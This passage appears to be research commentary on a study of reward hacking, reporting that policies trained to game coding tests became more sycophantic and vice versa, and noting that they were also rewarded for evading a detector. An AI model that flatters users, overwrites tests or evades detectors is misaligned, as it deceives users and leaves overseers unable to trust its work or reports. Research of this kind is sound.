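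Beigi and colleagues trained separate policies to exploit length, sycophancy or coding tests, and measured all three behaviours in each. Training on the coding exploits raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised gaming of the coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Lamparth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that exploiting either length or sycophancy also increases the other.

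But these policies also earned reward for evading a detector. They may therefore have carried over a general skill at getting past checks, which ordinary training on a length-biased reward doesn't teach. A cleaner experiment would let one policy exploit length with no detector, train a second on a reward without the length bias, and then give both coding tests they could overwrite.
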